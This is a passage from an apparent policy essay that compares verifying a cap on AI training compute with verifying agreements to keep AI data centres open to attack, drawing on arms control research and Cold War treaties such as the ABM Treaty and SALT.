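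These results suggest that power sensors could help pick out sites that deserve a closer look. They are weaker evidence that sensors could verify a cap if a state were hiding something. Scher and Thiergart expected sorting by power use to be difficult in that case, unless inspectors could also see some of the code. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that such sorting becomes less accurate when a developer divides training among several computing providers.

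### The dispute over quick measures

Governments might want a cap in a hurry, perhaps after an accident. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* asks what they could install within about a year that would leave inference running and still slow training substantially. It proposes three standards, and expects that meeting any one of them would probably be enough against today's training methods:

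- **Accounting for work or memory.** Inspectors can show that declared inference takes up more than 95% of the servers' computation or memory.
- **Wiping memory.** Inspectors erase the servers' memory every few minutes, so that a secretly trained model can't build up there.
- **Recomputing outputs.** Inspectors rerun samples of the servers' output so precisely that less than 0.01% of the traffic could carry hidden data.

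When the essay appeared, no known prototype met any of the three, and prototypes for recomputing outputs left about 1% of the traffic unexplained, a hundred times too much. The essay said wiping memory might be impractical, because inspectors would have to erase more than 99.99% of it. In a later note, however, the author thought governments could develop such measures at short notice and expected some prototypes within months. This forecast comes from someone close to the work, and the experiments above don't yet confirm it.

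The standards are strict because of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that looks a lot like inference. The model attempts many problems, which is ordinary inference. A program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to favour the better attempts. A model takes about two FLOP per weight for each word fragment it writes, and six for each one it learns from. If it writes ten attempts for every one it learns from, inference makes up 20 of every 26 FLOP, or 77% of the computation.

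A developer could therefore do much of this training on computers that inspectors had approved for inference, and make the adjustments on a smaller number of chips elsewhere. According to the essay, the weaker checks that exist as prototypes would hardly slow such a developer. This is a serious problem for a fine cap, because inspectors can't assume that inference is harmless. They also have to know which model is running and where its answers go.

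The estimates of readiness are closer than they sound because they describe different systems. Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team to take a few months to build a demonstration device, which might monitor a single server. Their software simulation handled 39 megabits per second, and one cable at the edge of a data centre can carry 2,500 times that. Other researchers, however, have built network equipment fast enough for part of the job. Harack and colleagues have in mind a whole system that could cover military computers and resist a hostile intelligence service. A prototype could therefore exist in 2027 while the full system could still be years away.

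Even a quick measure that worked might not work for long. The essay's guess is that developers would need at least a year to get around its stricter standards, and that governments could use that time to add better security to the chips themselves. The guess doesn't cover the case where AI systems are by then doing much of the research, since they might find new training methods within weeks. That is also when governments would most want a cap.

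### What a perfectly verified cap would miss

Even exact measurements of the computation used in every training run would give inspectors only a stand-in for what the finished models can do. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably took less computation to train than GPT-4.5, which came out six months earlier, though GPT-5 was more capable in most respects. If so, a cap set between the amounts the two models used would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed GPT-5.

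One such pair doesn't disprove the general link between training computation and capability. But a developer that has reached the cap has a strong reason to look for better methods, so a cap might encourage research that makes the cap less effective.

Reinforcement learning also makes the total harder to define. Governments would have to decide whether a cap counts the model's attempts at problems or only the adjustments to its weights. In the example where the model makes ten attempts for each one it learns from, leaving out the attempts would leave 77% of the computation uncounted. Including them would require inspectors to distinguish inference for training from inference for customers, and some might be for both, since developers can also use customers' conversations for training.

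A finished model can also do better if it has more time to work, or if many copies attempt the same problem. A model with a trillion weights uses about 2 × 10^19 FLOP to write ten million word fragments while working on a problem. Its owner could have it do this five million times before using as much computation as a 10^26 FLOP training run, and none of that computation would count towards a cap on training.

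States could add rules about how they use finished models, but inspectors would then have more to check. *Beyond Training* (2026) examines ways to verify such rules, including one in which a protected part of the computer certifies which model produced an answer. The necessary hardware already exists, and the paper estimates that companies could comply within two or three years, although neither OpenAI nor Anthropic documented such a service. The certificate would not by itself limit how long the model could work or how many copies could run.

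Cankaya concludes that inspectors learn too little from total training computation, and wants records detailed enough to identify every use of a model. Inspectors could then check rules about dangerous uses as well as rules about training. But they would have to do much more than the simple count of FLOP that made a cap attractive.

### How much harder a cap makes the inspectors' job

For a crude cap, the objection is largely right. Inspectors who have found and counted a rival's chips could use seals, a power meter and return visits to check that most of them are switched off. This is roughly as much work as checking that nobody has put the chips under a thicker roof. Verifying that the fast cables have been removed would take somewhat more work, because inspectors would have to examine the network inside each building and make sure nobody reconnected it.

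Verifying a fine-grained cap would require much more at every site than verifying agreed vulnerability, for which inspectors could count the chips and leave. Cankaya's design needs recorders on the cables, sensors for hidden transmissions, and continuous monitoring of the building's perimeter and everyone who touches the equipment. The owner would also have to store its records for as long as inspectors might want to test them.

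The financial cost may be modest once the equipment exists. Cankaya wants it to stay below 10% of the price of the hardware being monitored, and ideally below 1%. For the world's 20 million H100-equivalents, 1% would be the price of 200,000 of them, which governments could afford if they thought the alternative was a race to superintelligence. Time is the larger obstacle at present. Estimates by Scher and Thiergart and by Harack and colleagues suggest that rivals that began serious work now might have a dependable system in two to five years. They couldn't know beforehand that it would withstand a determined state.

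Governments that couldn't wait for better monitors could start with a crude cap and relax it as those monitors became available. For example, they could keep most of their chips sealed at first, then reconnect each group for inference once engineers had installed and tested its recorders. Inspectors would never have to certify more than the equipment could show, but both countries would have to give up most of their AI services until the equipment was ready.

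## Which agreement demands less trust?

Under an agreement to keep AI sites vulnerable, a state would rely less on its rival's declarations and on monitoring equipment than it would under a fine-grained cap on training. But the state would have to be willing to attack a nuclear-armed rival if the agreement failed, and to trust that rival not to attack without good reason.

### Where each agreement relies on trust

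A state has to trust its rival's declarations, the inspectors and their equipment, and the response to a breach. The table shows what the state would have to believe about each.

| Object of trust | Agreed vulnerability | Fine-grained training cap |
|---|---|---|
| The rival's declarations | The list of sites and chips is complete | The list is complete, and the account of what the chips did is true |
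| Inspectors and their equipment | Visitors count chips and examine roofs without passing on other secrets | Recorders and trusted computers work, and nobody uses them to steal weights or methods |
| The response to a breach | The injured state would attack in time, and neither state would attack without cause | The injured state would learn of the breach early enough to stop it or catch up |

Both agreements rely on a complete list of sites and chips, and nobody can yet confirm that such a list is complete. A crude cap, under which inspectors seal most chips and return to check the seals, requires little more trust in equipment than agreed vulnerability does. When it comes to trusting the list and the equipment, only the fine-grained cap is clearly more demanding than agreed vulnerability.

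Responding to a breach requires more trust under agreed vulnerability than under a training cap. A state that catches its rival breaking a cap can resume its own training, though it starts from behind, whereas one that catches its rival burying a data centre has to decide whether to use force. Meanwhile, its own sites remain exposed to a rival that could strike by mistake or to gain an advantage.

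### Why inspections can make a state less safe

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) asks why rival states spend so much on weapons when they could often keep the same balance of power more cheaply by agreeing to have fewer. The usual answer is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman find this incomplete, because a state could dispel the fear by letting its rival inspect any site. They argue that states refuse because an inspector who confirms that a base holds no forbidden missiles may also learn how to attack it.

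Their model has two states, one that might arm and one that monitors it. Each round goes roughly like this:

1. The monitoring state offers a settlement of their disputes or takes some costly action, such as a strike, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own.
2. The other state decides whether to admit monitors, and whether to accept the offer.
3. If it accepts, it decides whether to arm in secret. Trying costs *k* and succeeds with probability *λ*.
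4. If it has tried, the monitoring state finds out with probability *τ*, which is higher when monitors are inside the country.

For a deal to hold, cheating must not pay. Leaving out the discount that the model applies to later rewards, the condition is:

(*λ* + (1 − *λ*)*τ*) × *S* ≥ *λG* − *k*

Here *S* is the benefit of the deal, which a cheat loses when the monitoring state discovers the attempt or when the new weapons appear. *G* is how much better off the cheat would be with the new weapons than under punishment. Suppose *S* is 10, *G* is 30 and *k* is 1. If a secret attempt has a 10% chance of success each round, the monitoring state needs at least an 11% chance of detecting it, a minimum that Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement. If the chance of success doubles to 20%, the requirement rises to 38%. States therefore have to watch a rival much more closely when it can acquire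 the weapons quickly.

The security requirement sets a maximum on monitoring, which must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would rather attack than keep the deal. If the rivals need a 38% chance of detection, but any monitoring that achieves more than 30% would expose the inspected state to attack, they can't make a deal that both would keep, even though both would be better off with one.

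In the model, a deal is always possible if monitoring reveals nothing of military use, however quickly a state could arm and however decisive the new weapon would be. With perfect monitoring, a state that cheated would do no better than if there had never been a deal. The prospect of superintelligence therefore does not by itself make a training cap impossible. But nobody has monitoring for AI that is both good enough and safe enough.

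### Iraq and the years between the world wars

Coe and Vaynman's most striking evidence comes from Iraq, which had suspended its work on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors. Drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, they argue that Saddam Hussein did this because he feared for his life. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The security office that concealed the weapons programmes also ran his bodyguard. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to places like these, and senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq had weapons to hide.

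Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships but not armies or air forces. Warships took years to build, in open yards where spies could see them, so the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 needed no inspections. Aircraft were harder to limit because a civilian factory could switch to bombers quickly. Britain resisted the inspections that a limit on air and land forces would have needed, partly because its stocks of war material were so low. The head of its navy spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". If the French had seen how low the stocks were, they would have doubted Britain's promise to defend them against Germany.

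A government might be just as anxious to hide weakness in AI. Inspectors could find that many of its chips were broken or idle, or that its best model was worse than its rivals believed.

Coe and Vaynman also study the Cold War. They calculate that the arms races in their cases account for almost 40% of all arming in the past two centuries, but this figure measures military spending, not how many negotiations failed for the reason they give. The documents are good evidence that officials worried about what inspectors would learn, but weaker evidence that this worry alone prevented agreement, since most of these governments also had other reasons to distrust each other.

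### How hard it is to tell forbidden uses from permitted ones

Vaynman and Volpe (2023) ask in *Dual Use Deception* which technologies make this problem worst. They classify 24 weapons technologies by how easily an observer can distinguish military from civilian uses, and by how widely armies and the civilian economy use each technology. Inspectors need a closer look when the uses are hard to tell apart, and that look reveals more about the rest of the military and economy when the technology is widely used.

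| Technology | Example | What states have been able to agree |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish, few uses | Long-range missiles after 1970 | Limits with a wide choice of monitoring methods |
| Hard to distinguish, few uses | Production of nuclear fuel | Limits with intrusive inspections |
| Easy to distinguish, many uses | Warships | Limits checked by spies and satellites, or by restricted inspections |
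| Hard to distinguish, many uses | Weapons against satellites after 1970 | Almost nothing |

Vaynman and Volpe call the last row the "dead zone". In the late 1970s, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to count the American Space Shuttle as an anti-satellite weapon, since a craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. American officials said the shuttle would never have that role but struggled to find a way to prove it. The United States later decided that inspections of space systems would reveal too much about its other military capabilities. Of the five technologies in the dead zone, only biotechnology produced an arms control agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems.

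Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to end up in the dead zone too, because an AI system's purpose is hidden in its code and both armies and companies will use AI for almost everything. This is a forecast, since AI isn't among the 24 technologies they studied, and their rules for choosing cases exclude components such as microprocessors. They also have in mind limits on military AI. A training cap would cover every large run, military or civilian, so inspectors wouldn't have to tell the two apart. But a fine-grained cap is still close to the dead zone, because inspectors would have to distinguish training from inference, which reinforcement learning makes difficult, and inspecting chips that serve so many purposes would expose a great deal.

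Checking a data centre's exposure is more like checking a warship, because a bunker doesn't look like an ordinary data hall, even though computing has many uses. On Vaynman and Volpe's account, states could then rely on satellites and restricted visits, which is what supporters of agreed vulnerability have in mind. The comparison doesn't hold for secret stocks of chips, since a crate of chips is much easier to hide than a warship.

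An American official made nearly the same distinction in 1967, while discussing how to check that other countries weren't building nuclear weapons. Vaynman and Volpe quote the official as saying that the United States could often locate nuclear facilities by itself, but "what goes on in those facilities is usually impossible to determine without inspection." Many states later accepted nuclear inspectors. Vaynman and Volpe's explanation is that nuclear technology has narrow uses, so an inspector at a reactor learned little about the rest of a country's armed forces. An inspector who could see what an AI data centre was working on might learn much more.

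### Separating the answer from the secrets

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies both theories to AI. Daley, the chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, considers a US–China agreement that would require each side to declare training runs above a certain size in advance and let the other side monitor them. This is milder than a cap because declared runs could be any size, but inspectors would need much the same information to check compliance.

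Even modest monitoring could reveal more than intended. A series of simple reports that a company had complied might show how often it ran large experiments. Records of broken chips might show how reliable a country's computers were. A rival could combine these with satellite images, job advertisements and data on power use, and store them until it had better AI systems to analyse them. Vaynman argued more generally in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) that better monitoring technology doesn't always make arms control easier, because a rival can use the same information to gain a military advantage.

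Daley expects a vicious circle. A state that fears spying restricts what inspectors may see. Its rival then becomes less certain that the state has complied, and opponents of the agreement use that uncertainty to demand more access, which increases the first state's fear of spying. Better monitoring technology can speed this up because it helps both inspectors and spies.

He therefore proposes that monitoring systems meet a standard he calls filterability. The evidence that a state has complied must be separable from its other secrets, and the state must be able to check for itself what inspectors collected, kept and passed on, rather than rely on their promises to ignore what they weren't supposed to see. The cable recorder designed by Cankaya and colleagues is an attempt at this, because it sends out only hashes that the owner can check. Daley says researchers have measured and reduced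 leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but that it is still a conjecture that a whole monitoring system could meet the standard against a hostile state.

An agreement to keep AI sites vulnerable demands less trust in inspectors. An inspector can count the chips in a hall and measure the thickness of its roof without learning anything about the models inside. The inspector could leave with only a few numbers and some photographs that the owner had already checked.

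Harack and colleagues are more optimistic about monitoring computations. They forecast that a few years of work would be enough, even assuming that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret purposes and that a treaty might have to cover those uses. They also advise states to keep AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible. An inspector at a remote commercial data centre could then see fewer unrelated secrets. This advice helps less with an intelligence agency's own chips, because the computing itself is secret.

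### What a vulnerable state has already given away

Coe and Vaynman's argument lends some support to the objection that states able to verify agreed vulnerability might as well verify a cap. Inspectors might help a rival aim its missiles, which is one good reason to keep them out. Coe and Vaynman use this risk to explain why the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran allowed close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. Access to those bases might have given the United States useful targeting information.

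A state that agrees to stay vulnerable has largely given up this reason to refuse workload inspections. Its rival knows where the sites are and has probably seen how the halls, substations and cooling equipment fit together. The state has also promised not to protect the sites. If inspectors returned to check workloads, they would learn little more that could help an attacker.

However, the state would still have secrets unrelated to targeting. A rival that copied its model weights would gain a model that cost billions of dollars to develop. A rival that learned a better training method could use it at every site it owned, and the state could never take the method back. Records of an intelligence agency's computations might reveal whom it was watching. A government could reasonably let its rival photograph every roof and still refuse it access to the computers. This supports the reply that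 a cap is much harder to accept, even for a state whose buildings are already open to attack.

Verifying agreed vulnerability would still involve some military secrets. A complete list of chips has to include those that belong to armies and spy agencies, and even a count of them might reveal how seriously a state takes military AI.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal fails the security requirement if it makes attacking too attractive to the monitoring state. Agreed vulnerability raises a problem here that training limits don't, because it makes attacking easier on purpose. The main safeguard is retaliation. Data centres don't contain missiles, so a state that had lost most of its data centres could still destroy most of the attacker's.

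The United States would have more to lose than China. Epoch AI estimates that the United States has around 14 million H100-equivalents and China around two million. If each destroyed 90% of the other's, the United States would lose 12.6 million and China 1.8 million, and the American lead would shrink from 12 million to 1.2 million. A government that was far behind might find this exchange tempting, although China would probably struggle to destroy that much American computing power.

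### Outside evaluators at AI companies

American developers have recently become more willing to admit outside evaluators. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* for independent evaluators to work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

These pledges suggest that developers think outsiders can work close to their models without an unacceptable risk to weights and methods. They are very weak evidence of whether the United States and China would accept each other's inspectors. The companies made the pledges voluntarily and could withdraw them, and an independent evaluator doesn't report to a foreign government. The pledges also leave open how much of military computing inspectors could see. Several years of evaluators working inside the companies without a serious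 leak would be better evidence that inspections can take place without exposing secrets, at least for commercial models.

### How much warning each breach gives

A state usually has much more time to react to fortification than to a forbidden training run. The table uses the earlier estimates for building underground and the H100 figures for training. The training times are for a site with about 199,000 H100-equivalents, Epoch AI's estimate for Google's Omaha site.

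| Action | Approximate time needed |
|---|---|
| Burying a new site of one gigawatt | 3 to 18 years |
| Moving mobile air defences to an open site | Days |
| Training with 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 73 days |
| Training with 10^26 FLOP | 15 days |
| Copying a trillion-weight model over a ten-gigabit connection | 13 minutes |

Rivals can watch a data centre being buried for months or years. Training is harder to spot because the equipment is already in place and the owner only has to change what it does. At a site of Omaha's size, a 10^26 FLOP run could begin and end between two monthly visits. Stored records might reveal the run later, but only after the model existed.

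For this reason Daley wants reports during training and a quick procedure for challenging suspicious activity. States could also gain time by setting the cap below the level they fear. If they feared a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP and set the cap at 10^26, inspectors who noticed a run crossing the cap at an Omaha-sized site would have about 58 days before it reached 5 × 10^26. A larger site would leave less time, and better training methods would shrink the margin every year.

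Under agreed vulnerability, a state gets long warning of construction, but not of a rival's bid for dominance in a building that has been open to attack all along, which could happen much faster. Hendrycks and Khoja expect automated AI research to take months or years to lead to superintelligence, but they report that David Abecassis, who wrote MIRI's essay on MAIM, thinks it could take days or weeks. In the faster case, a government might be certain that it could hit its rival's data centres and still not know that it needed to.

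Hendrycks and Khoja reply that if automated research proved too late a trigger, inspections could help states commit to earlier red lines. That is reasonable, but an earlier red line would probably concern the size or type of a training run, so states would need some workload verification after all.

### After the weights are copied

Because finished weights are easy to copy, late detection is a serious problem for both agreements. Daley says that detecting a run only after the developer has copied the model provides "information, not a warning." Under a cap, the injured state learns that it has been deceived but can't undo the training. Under agreed vulnerability, it can destroy the building where the training took place, but the developer still has a copy of the model.

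An attack might do some good even then, because the model needs chips to run. "Superintelligence Strategy", the paper that proposed MAIM, describes 10,000 copies of an AI doing research. If the model has a trillion weights and each copy writes 100 word fragments a second, they would need 2 × 10^18 FLOP per second. That would take about 5,000 H100s at the 40% efficiency assumed for training, or 20,000 at 10%, which may be more realistic for inference. The copies would also need computers for their experiments. Destroying nearly all of a state's computing could therefore delay such a project for some time.

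But 20,000 chips would need only about 24 megawatts, excluding cooling. A state could keep that many at a hidden site and send the weights there as soon as training ended. An attacker would have to strike before then, or find the hidden site as well. Even an attack during training might come too late if the developer had saved a recent copy of the model elsewhere.

### Whether vulnerability enforces itself

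Supporters of agreed vulnerability can argue that it needs less trust because an injured state can enforce it without waiting for a court or a treaty body's vote. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that the threat doesn't depend on proving who carried out an attack. A government that expects its training runs to fail has less reason to start them, whoever is responsible.

A state injured by a breach of a cap can also act alone, by resuming its own training. Coe and Vaynman's model treats strikes, sanctions and arms build-ups as equivalent, since each preserves a state's relative power but also burdens the state that uses it. They may not be equivalent for AI. If a rival is only a few months ahead and its lead isn't decisive, resuming training may be an adequate response. But if the rival is weeks away from dominance, the injured state has to stop the project, and the vulnerability of the rival's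 sites becomes much more valuable. Self-enforcement therefore matters most when the injured state has the least time to find out what is happening.

An attack also takes resolve. MIRI defines a deterrent threat as a credible commitment to impose a cost when someone crosses a clearly communicated red line. The rival has to believe that a government would bomb a nuclear power's data centre, and that government has to be fairly sure of its target and timing. An essay in AI Frontiers argues that observing a rival's progress is harder than the MAIM paper acknowledges.

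A government would need to be more certain of the threat to justify an attack if its rival had copied the weights. Suppose it thinks its rival's dominance would be five times as bad as the conflict an attack would start. If an attack has a 90% chance of stopping the project, it is worthwhile only if the government is at least 22% sure that the project is a real bid for dominance. If the rival has probably copied the weights and the chance of success is 30%, the government would have to be at least 67% sure. The longer it waits for better evidence, the more likely an attack is to fail.

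Hendrycks and Khoja think critics demand too much precision. They point out that American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack without saying exactly what would provoke one, and that nobody has taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack. The example isn't very strong, because there may be other reasons nobody has done so. A national blackout is also impossible to miss, whereas a dangerous training run looks much like a harmless one from outside.

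Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, raise a different doubt. They argue that a state that gives up its AI project under threat loses about as much as one whose project is destroyed, so it may as well carry on and hope. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that threats would still be useful, because the state would have to spend heavily on protection and might choose less risky methods of development, and its rivals would learn how determined it was. This is a good argument for using threats to slow a rival down, but a weaker one for relying on threats alone to stop it.

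Iraq's history also weakens Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that a state would confirm its belligerent intentions by hardening its AI project and refusing transparency. American officials wrongly drew a similar conclusion from Saddam's locked palaces. A government might refuse inspectors because it had a secret AI project, or because the building they asked to see also housed its codebreakers.

States could make mistakes less harmful by starting with smaller responses. For a breach of a monitoring agreement, Daley suggests extra inspections or a suspension of access to each other's markets. MAIM also starts with smaller steps, spying and covert sabotage, but these depend on weak computer security. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that AI may improve surveillance enough to make covert sabotage increasingly infeasible. If AI projects also became very resistant to cyberattack, MAIM would depend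 entirely on the threat of missile strikes, a situation the paper describes as dangerously unstable. An agreement that let states protect their computers from hackers but not from missiles would move them closer to that situation.

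## What did Cold War treaties find easier to verify?

The closest precedent for agreed vulnerability is the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which Hendrycks and colleagues take as their model. Comparing it with US and Soviet limits on missiles and bombs gives only mixed support to the idea that vulnerability is generally easier to verify than capability. The two countries could check limits on large objects that took years to build, whether defences or weapons, but they argued for years about things satellites couldn't see.

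### How the ABM Treaty kept both sides open to attack

A missile defence tracks incoming warheads by radar and fires interceptor missiles to destroy them. Each government feared that it would have to build many more missiles to overcome its rival's defences if they covered a whole country. A well-defended state might also dare to strike first, expecting its defences to stop the missiles its rival had left.

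The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems*, as reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, therefore banned a nationwide defence and any "base" for one. Each side could defend two areas, its capital and one field of missile silos, with up to 100 launchers and 100 interceptors at each. In 1974 the two sides cut this to one area each. The treaty also banned defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on vehicles, which a state could have spread across the country quickly and a rival would have struggled to count.

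In practice, this agreement to stay vulnerable capped military hardware, so nobody had to verify that an attack on Moscow or Washington would succeed. The treaty didn't require either side to expose its weapons, and both kept some missiles in hardened silos and hid others in submarines. A pledge not to protect AI sites would be closer to a promise not to harden missile silos, which neither side ever made.

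The two governments had done intensive research into ways of checking an agreement without entering each other's territory, according to the Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*. They settled on national technical means. Article XII of the treaty set three rules:

- Each side would use its own technical means to check compliance.
- Neither would interfere with the other's. The Department of State (1972) gave interference with a satellite in orbit as an example of what this prohibited.
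- Neither would deliberately conceal things in ways that impeded this checking, although they could continue their existing construction and assembly practices.

The exception in the third rule allowed factories to keep their roofs. A similar rule for AI might forbid camouflage over cooling towers but allow ordinary buildings.

The negotiators left out research because it would have been very hard to check. Their limits applied once a prototype left the laboratory for field testing. They also set up a Standing Consultative Commission, where officials from both sides could raise suspicions in private.

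### Why radars gave the best warning

A state could hide interceptor missiles in sheds, but the missiles were of little use without large radars to find and track their targets. These radars took years to build and were too big to hide. If the Soviet Union had started building many in forbidden places, the United States would have had years to respond before the defence worked.

Both sides also needed large radars to warn of a missile attack, and a warning radar can look much like one built to guide interceptors. The negotiators solved most of this problem by allowing new early-warning radars only at the edge of a state's territory, facing outward. There they could detect approaching missiles but could do little to guide a defence of the interior, and an attacker could easily destroy them. Inspectors could check a radar's location and direction by satellite, without having to work out what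 its owner intended.

The negotiators also limited the "potential" of most other phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically and can follow many targets at once. They defined potential as average emitted power in watts multiplied by antenna area in square metres, and set the limit at three million. A radar with a 300-square-metre antenna emitting 10,000 watts would just reach it. Satellites could measure the antenna, but estimating the power required intercepting the radar's signals once it was running.

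The limit did not apply to radars for tracking objects in space or for checking compliance with arms control treaties. These exceptions made a radar's purpose matter again, and the Soviet Union relied on one of them in the treaty's most serious dispute.

### The Krasnoyarsk radar

In 1983 American intelligence discovered a large phased-array radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in central Siberia. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*, it consisted of two ten-storey buildings and faced northeast, towards a border almost 3,000 miles away. Even the nearest border was about 460 miles away. If it was an early-warning radar, its location clearly violated the ABM Treaty.

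Satellites were slow to find the Soviet radar site. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol* attributed the delay to cloud and the long Arctic night, even though the best satellites could detect objects four inches across. They still found the site years before the radar could have worked.

The Soviet Union said the radar was for tracking objects in space. American officials replied that it looked like other Soviet early-warning radars and filled a large gap in their coverage. In the National Security Archive's *Considerations on issues relating to “violations” of the ABM Treaty*, Soviet officials countered that the United States had put a new phased-array radar into service outside its own territory, at Thule in Greenland.

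In September 1987 the Soviet Union let a team from the US Congress inside the Krasnoyarsk radar station. The visitors found that it had windows on most floors, had no protection against nuclear blast and depended on outside electricity. The radar also reportedly used a low frequency that suited early warning but would have made it poor at guiding interceptors. The Soviet Union had probably chosen the site to save money, since covering the same gap in radar coverage legally might have taken two radars in remote northeastern Siberia. The visit made the violation look less dangerous, which satellite images alone could not have done.

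The dispute lasted two more years. The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility* reported that in July 1988 the Soviet Union offered to dismantle the radar if the United States agreed to observe the treaty for another nine or ten years. The Soviets later handed the site to their Academy of Sciences. An ambassador quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Academy Gets Disputed Radar Post* thought the Americans were determined to extract an admission from the Soviets, who were equally determined not to give one.

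The Soviet Union agreed to dismantle the radar without conditions in September 1989. The next month, Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that building a station "equal in size to the Egyptian Pyramids" had openly violated the treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*.

The Krasnoyarsk radar supports the claim that a rival can see a large forbidden structure in time to respond. But the Soviet Union took six years after the radar's discovery to admit the violation, and did so only after Mikhail Gorbachev had changed its foreign policy. A government that found a half-built bunker for AI chips could face a similar argument over whether it was a shelter or a warehouse.

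### Air defence missiles that might stop a ballistic missile

The ABM Treaty also covered a less visible way to cheat. The Soviet Union had large numbers of surface-to-air missiles for shooting down aircraft. If it secretly improved them enough to destroy ballistic missile warheads, it could get a nationwide defence without building many new sites. The treaty banned such upgrades and the testing of air defence missiles or their radars "in an ABM mode", but did not define the phrase.

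Three months after the treaty was signed, Major General Lew Allen, who ran an office that developed American spy satellites, wrote in a secret memo that an ABM "masquerading as a SAM [surface-to-air missile] poses difficult problems" (Air Force Office of Special Projects, *SALT Verification*, 1972, since declassified). He thought photographs would hardly help unless analysts could recognise the buildings where the Soviets stored nuclear warheads. The Soviets could also stop a missile from broadcasting flight data without arousing suspicion, because air defence missiles were often tested without such broadcasts.

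The United States therefore planned to watch the tests. A new defence would need testing against fast targets, and the treaty confined ABM tests to agreed ranges. American negotiators had listed the kinds of test they would count as violations, such as firing an air defence missile higher than any aircraft could fly. The Soviet Union never accepted this list as binding.

The first dispute was over a radar from the Soviet SA-5 air defence system, which American intelligence saw operating during ABM tests at Sary Shagan, in Kazakhstan, in 1973 and 1974. The radar might have been tracking the tests for safety, or the Soviets might have been learning to use it against missiles. The United States raised the matter in the Standing Consultative Commission, and the activity soon stopped. In 1978 the two sides agreed on a definition of "testing in an ABM mode", and in 1985 they added further restrictions.

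Even a good definition of a forbidden test did not settle how capable a permitted system could be. In the 1980s the Soviet Union tested a newer air defence missile, the SA-12, against ballistic missiles with a range of about 900 kilometres. The treaty allowed defences against short-range missiles, and the United States was improving its own Patriot system for the same purpose. Negotiators did not agree on a line between these and forbidden defences until 1997, when they set limits on the speed and range of test targets. Those limits never took effect, and the United States left the treaty in 2002.

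So the main treaty for keeping states vulnerable posed a problem much like distinguishing AI training from inference. In both cases the equipment is visible and permitted, but an observer has to find out what it can do or how its owner is using it. However, missile tests took place at a few known ranges, whereas a developer can test new training methods on almost any cluster.

### Missile limits signed on the same day

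On 26 May 1972 the two countries also signed the Interim Agreement, which limited offensive missiles for five years. It capped capability and used the same verification clause as the ABM Treaty. The Department of State put the number of launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles at 1,054 for the United States and about 1,618 for the Soviet Union, including those under construction. The agreement barred both sides from starting to build more fixed launchers and set ceilings on missile submarines and their launch tubes.

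Countries could use satellites to count silos and watch submarines in shipyards, so limits on these launchers were about as easy to check as limits on radars. Negotiators counted launchers instead of missiles because missiles were easier to hide. A spare missile was less threatening without a silo or submarine to fire it from, much as spare AI chips are less threatening without a data center to power and cool them.

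The agreement did not limit the number of warheads on each missile. A missile with several independently aimed warheads could attack several targets, but its silo might look the same from above as one holding a single-warhead missile. The State Department noted that the agreement allowed the United States to convert its launchers to hold Minuteman III and Poseidon missiles, both of which could carry multiple warheads. By the mid-1970s the United States had put three warheads on each of 550 Minuteman missiles, adding 1,100 warheads without building new silos.

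Verification was only part of the reason for this gap. In 1970 the United States proposed a ban on testing and deploying multiple warheads, with on-site inspections. The Soviet Union proposed a ban on producing and deploying them that would have allowed tests to continue. The United States had already tested such weapons and the Soviet Union had not, so each proposal favoured the side that made it. Perhaps neither government wanted a ban enough to accept the inspections it would have required.

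### How negotiators learned to count warheads

The next agreement, SALT II, limited missiles with multiple warheads. A November 1975 draft in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library still listed verification of these missiles as unresolved, and the two sides did not sign the treaty until 1979.

Cold War treaties solved much of the verification problem with counting rules. If a state had ever flight-tested a type of missile with multiple warheads, every missile of that type counted as having them, even if some carried only one. Launchers built for such missiles also counted as multiple-warhead launchers. At two Soviet bases, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, silos for single-warhead missiles looked too much like silos for multiple-warhead missiles, so the Soviet Union agreed to count them all as multiple-warhead launchers. The United States could then count launchers by satellite and monitor flight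 tests with other sensors, without looking inside any missile.

Missile tests remained hard to verify because the Soviet Union encoded some of the data its missiles broadcast in flight. The US Senate never ratified SALT II, but both countries largely observed it for several years.

A similar rule for AI might treat every large cluster with fast internal cables as a training site, whatever its owner said it was doing. Inspectors could then limit such clusters without examining their workloads. As with missiles, the rule would count some harmless equipment as dangerous.

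On-site inspection became a major part of arms control with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987. The treaty banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and the two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 of them. Inspectors checked the declared stocks, watched the destruction and made short-notice visits to former bases. They could also monitor the gates of one missile factory in each country for up to 13 years.

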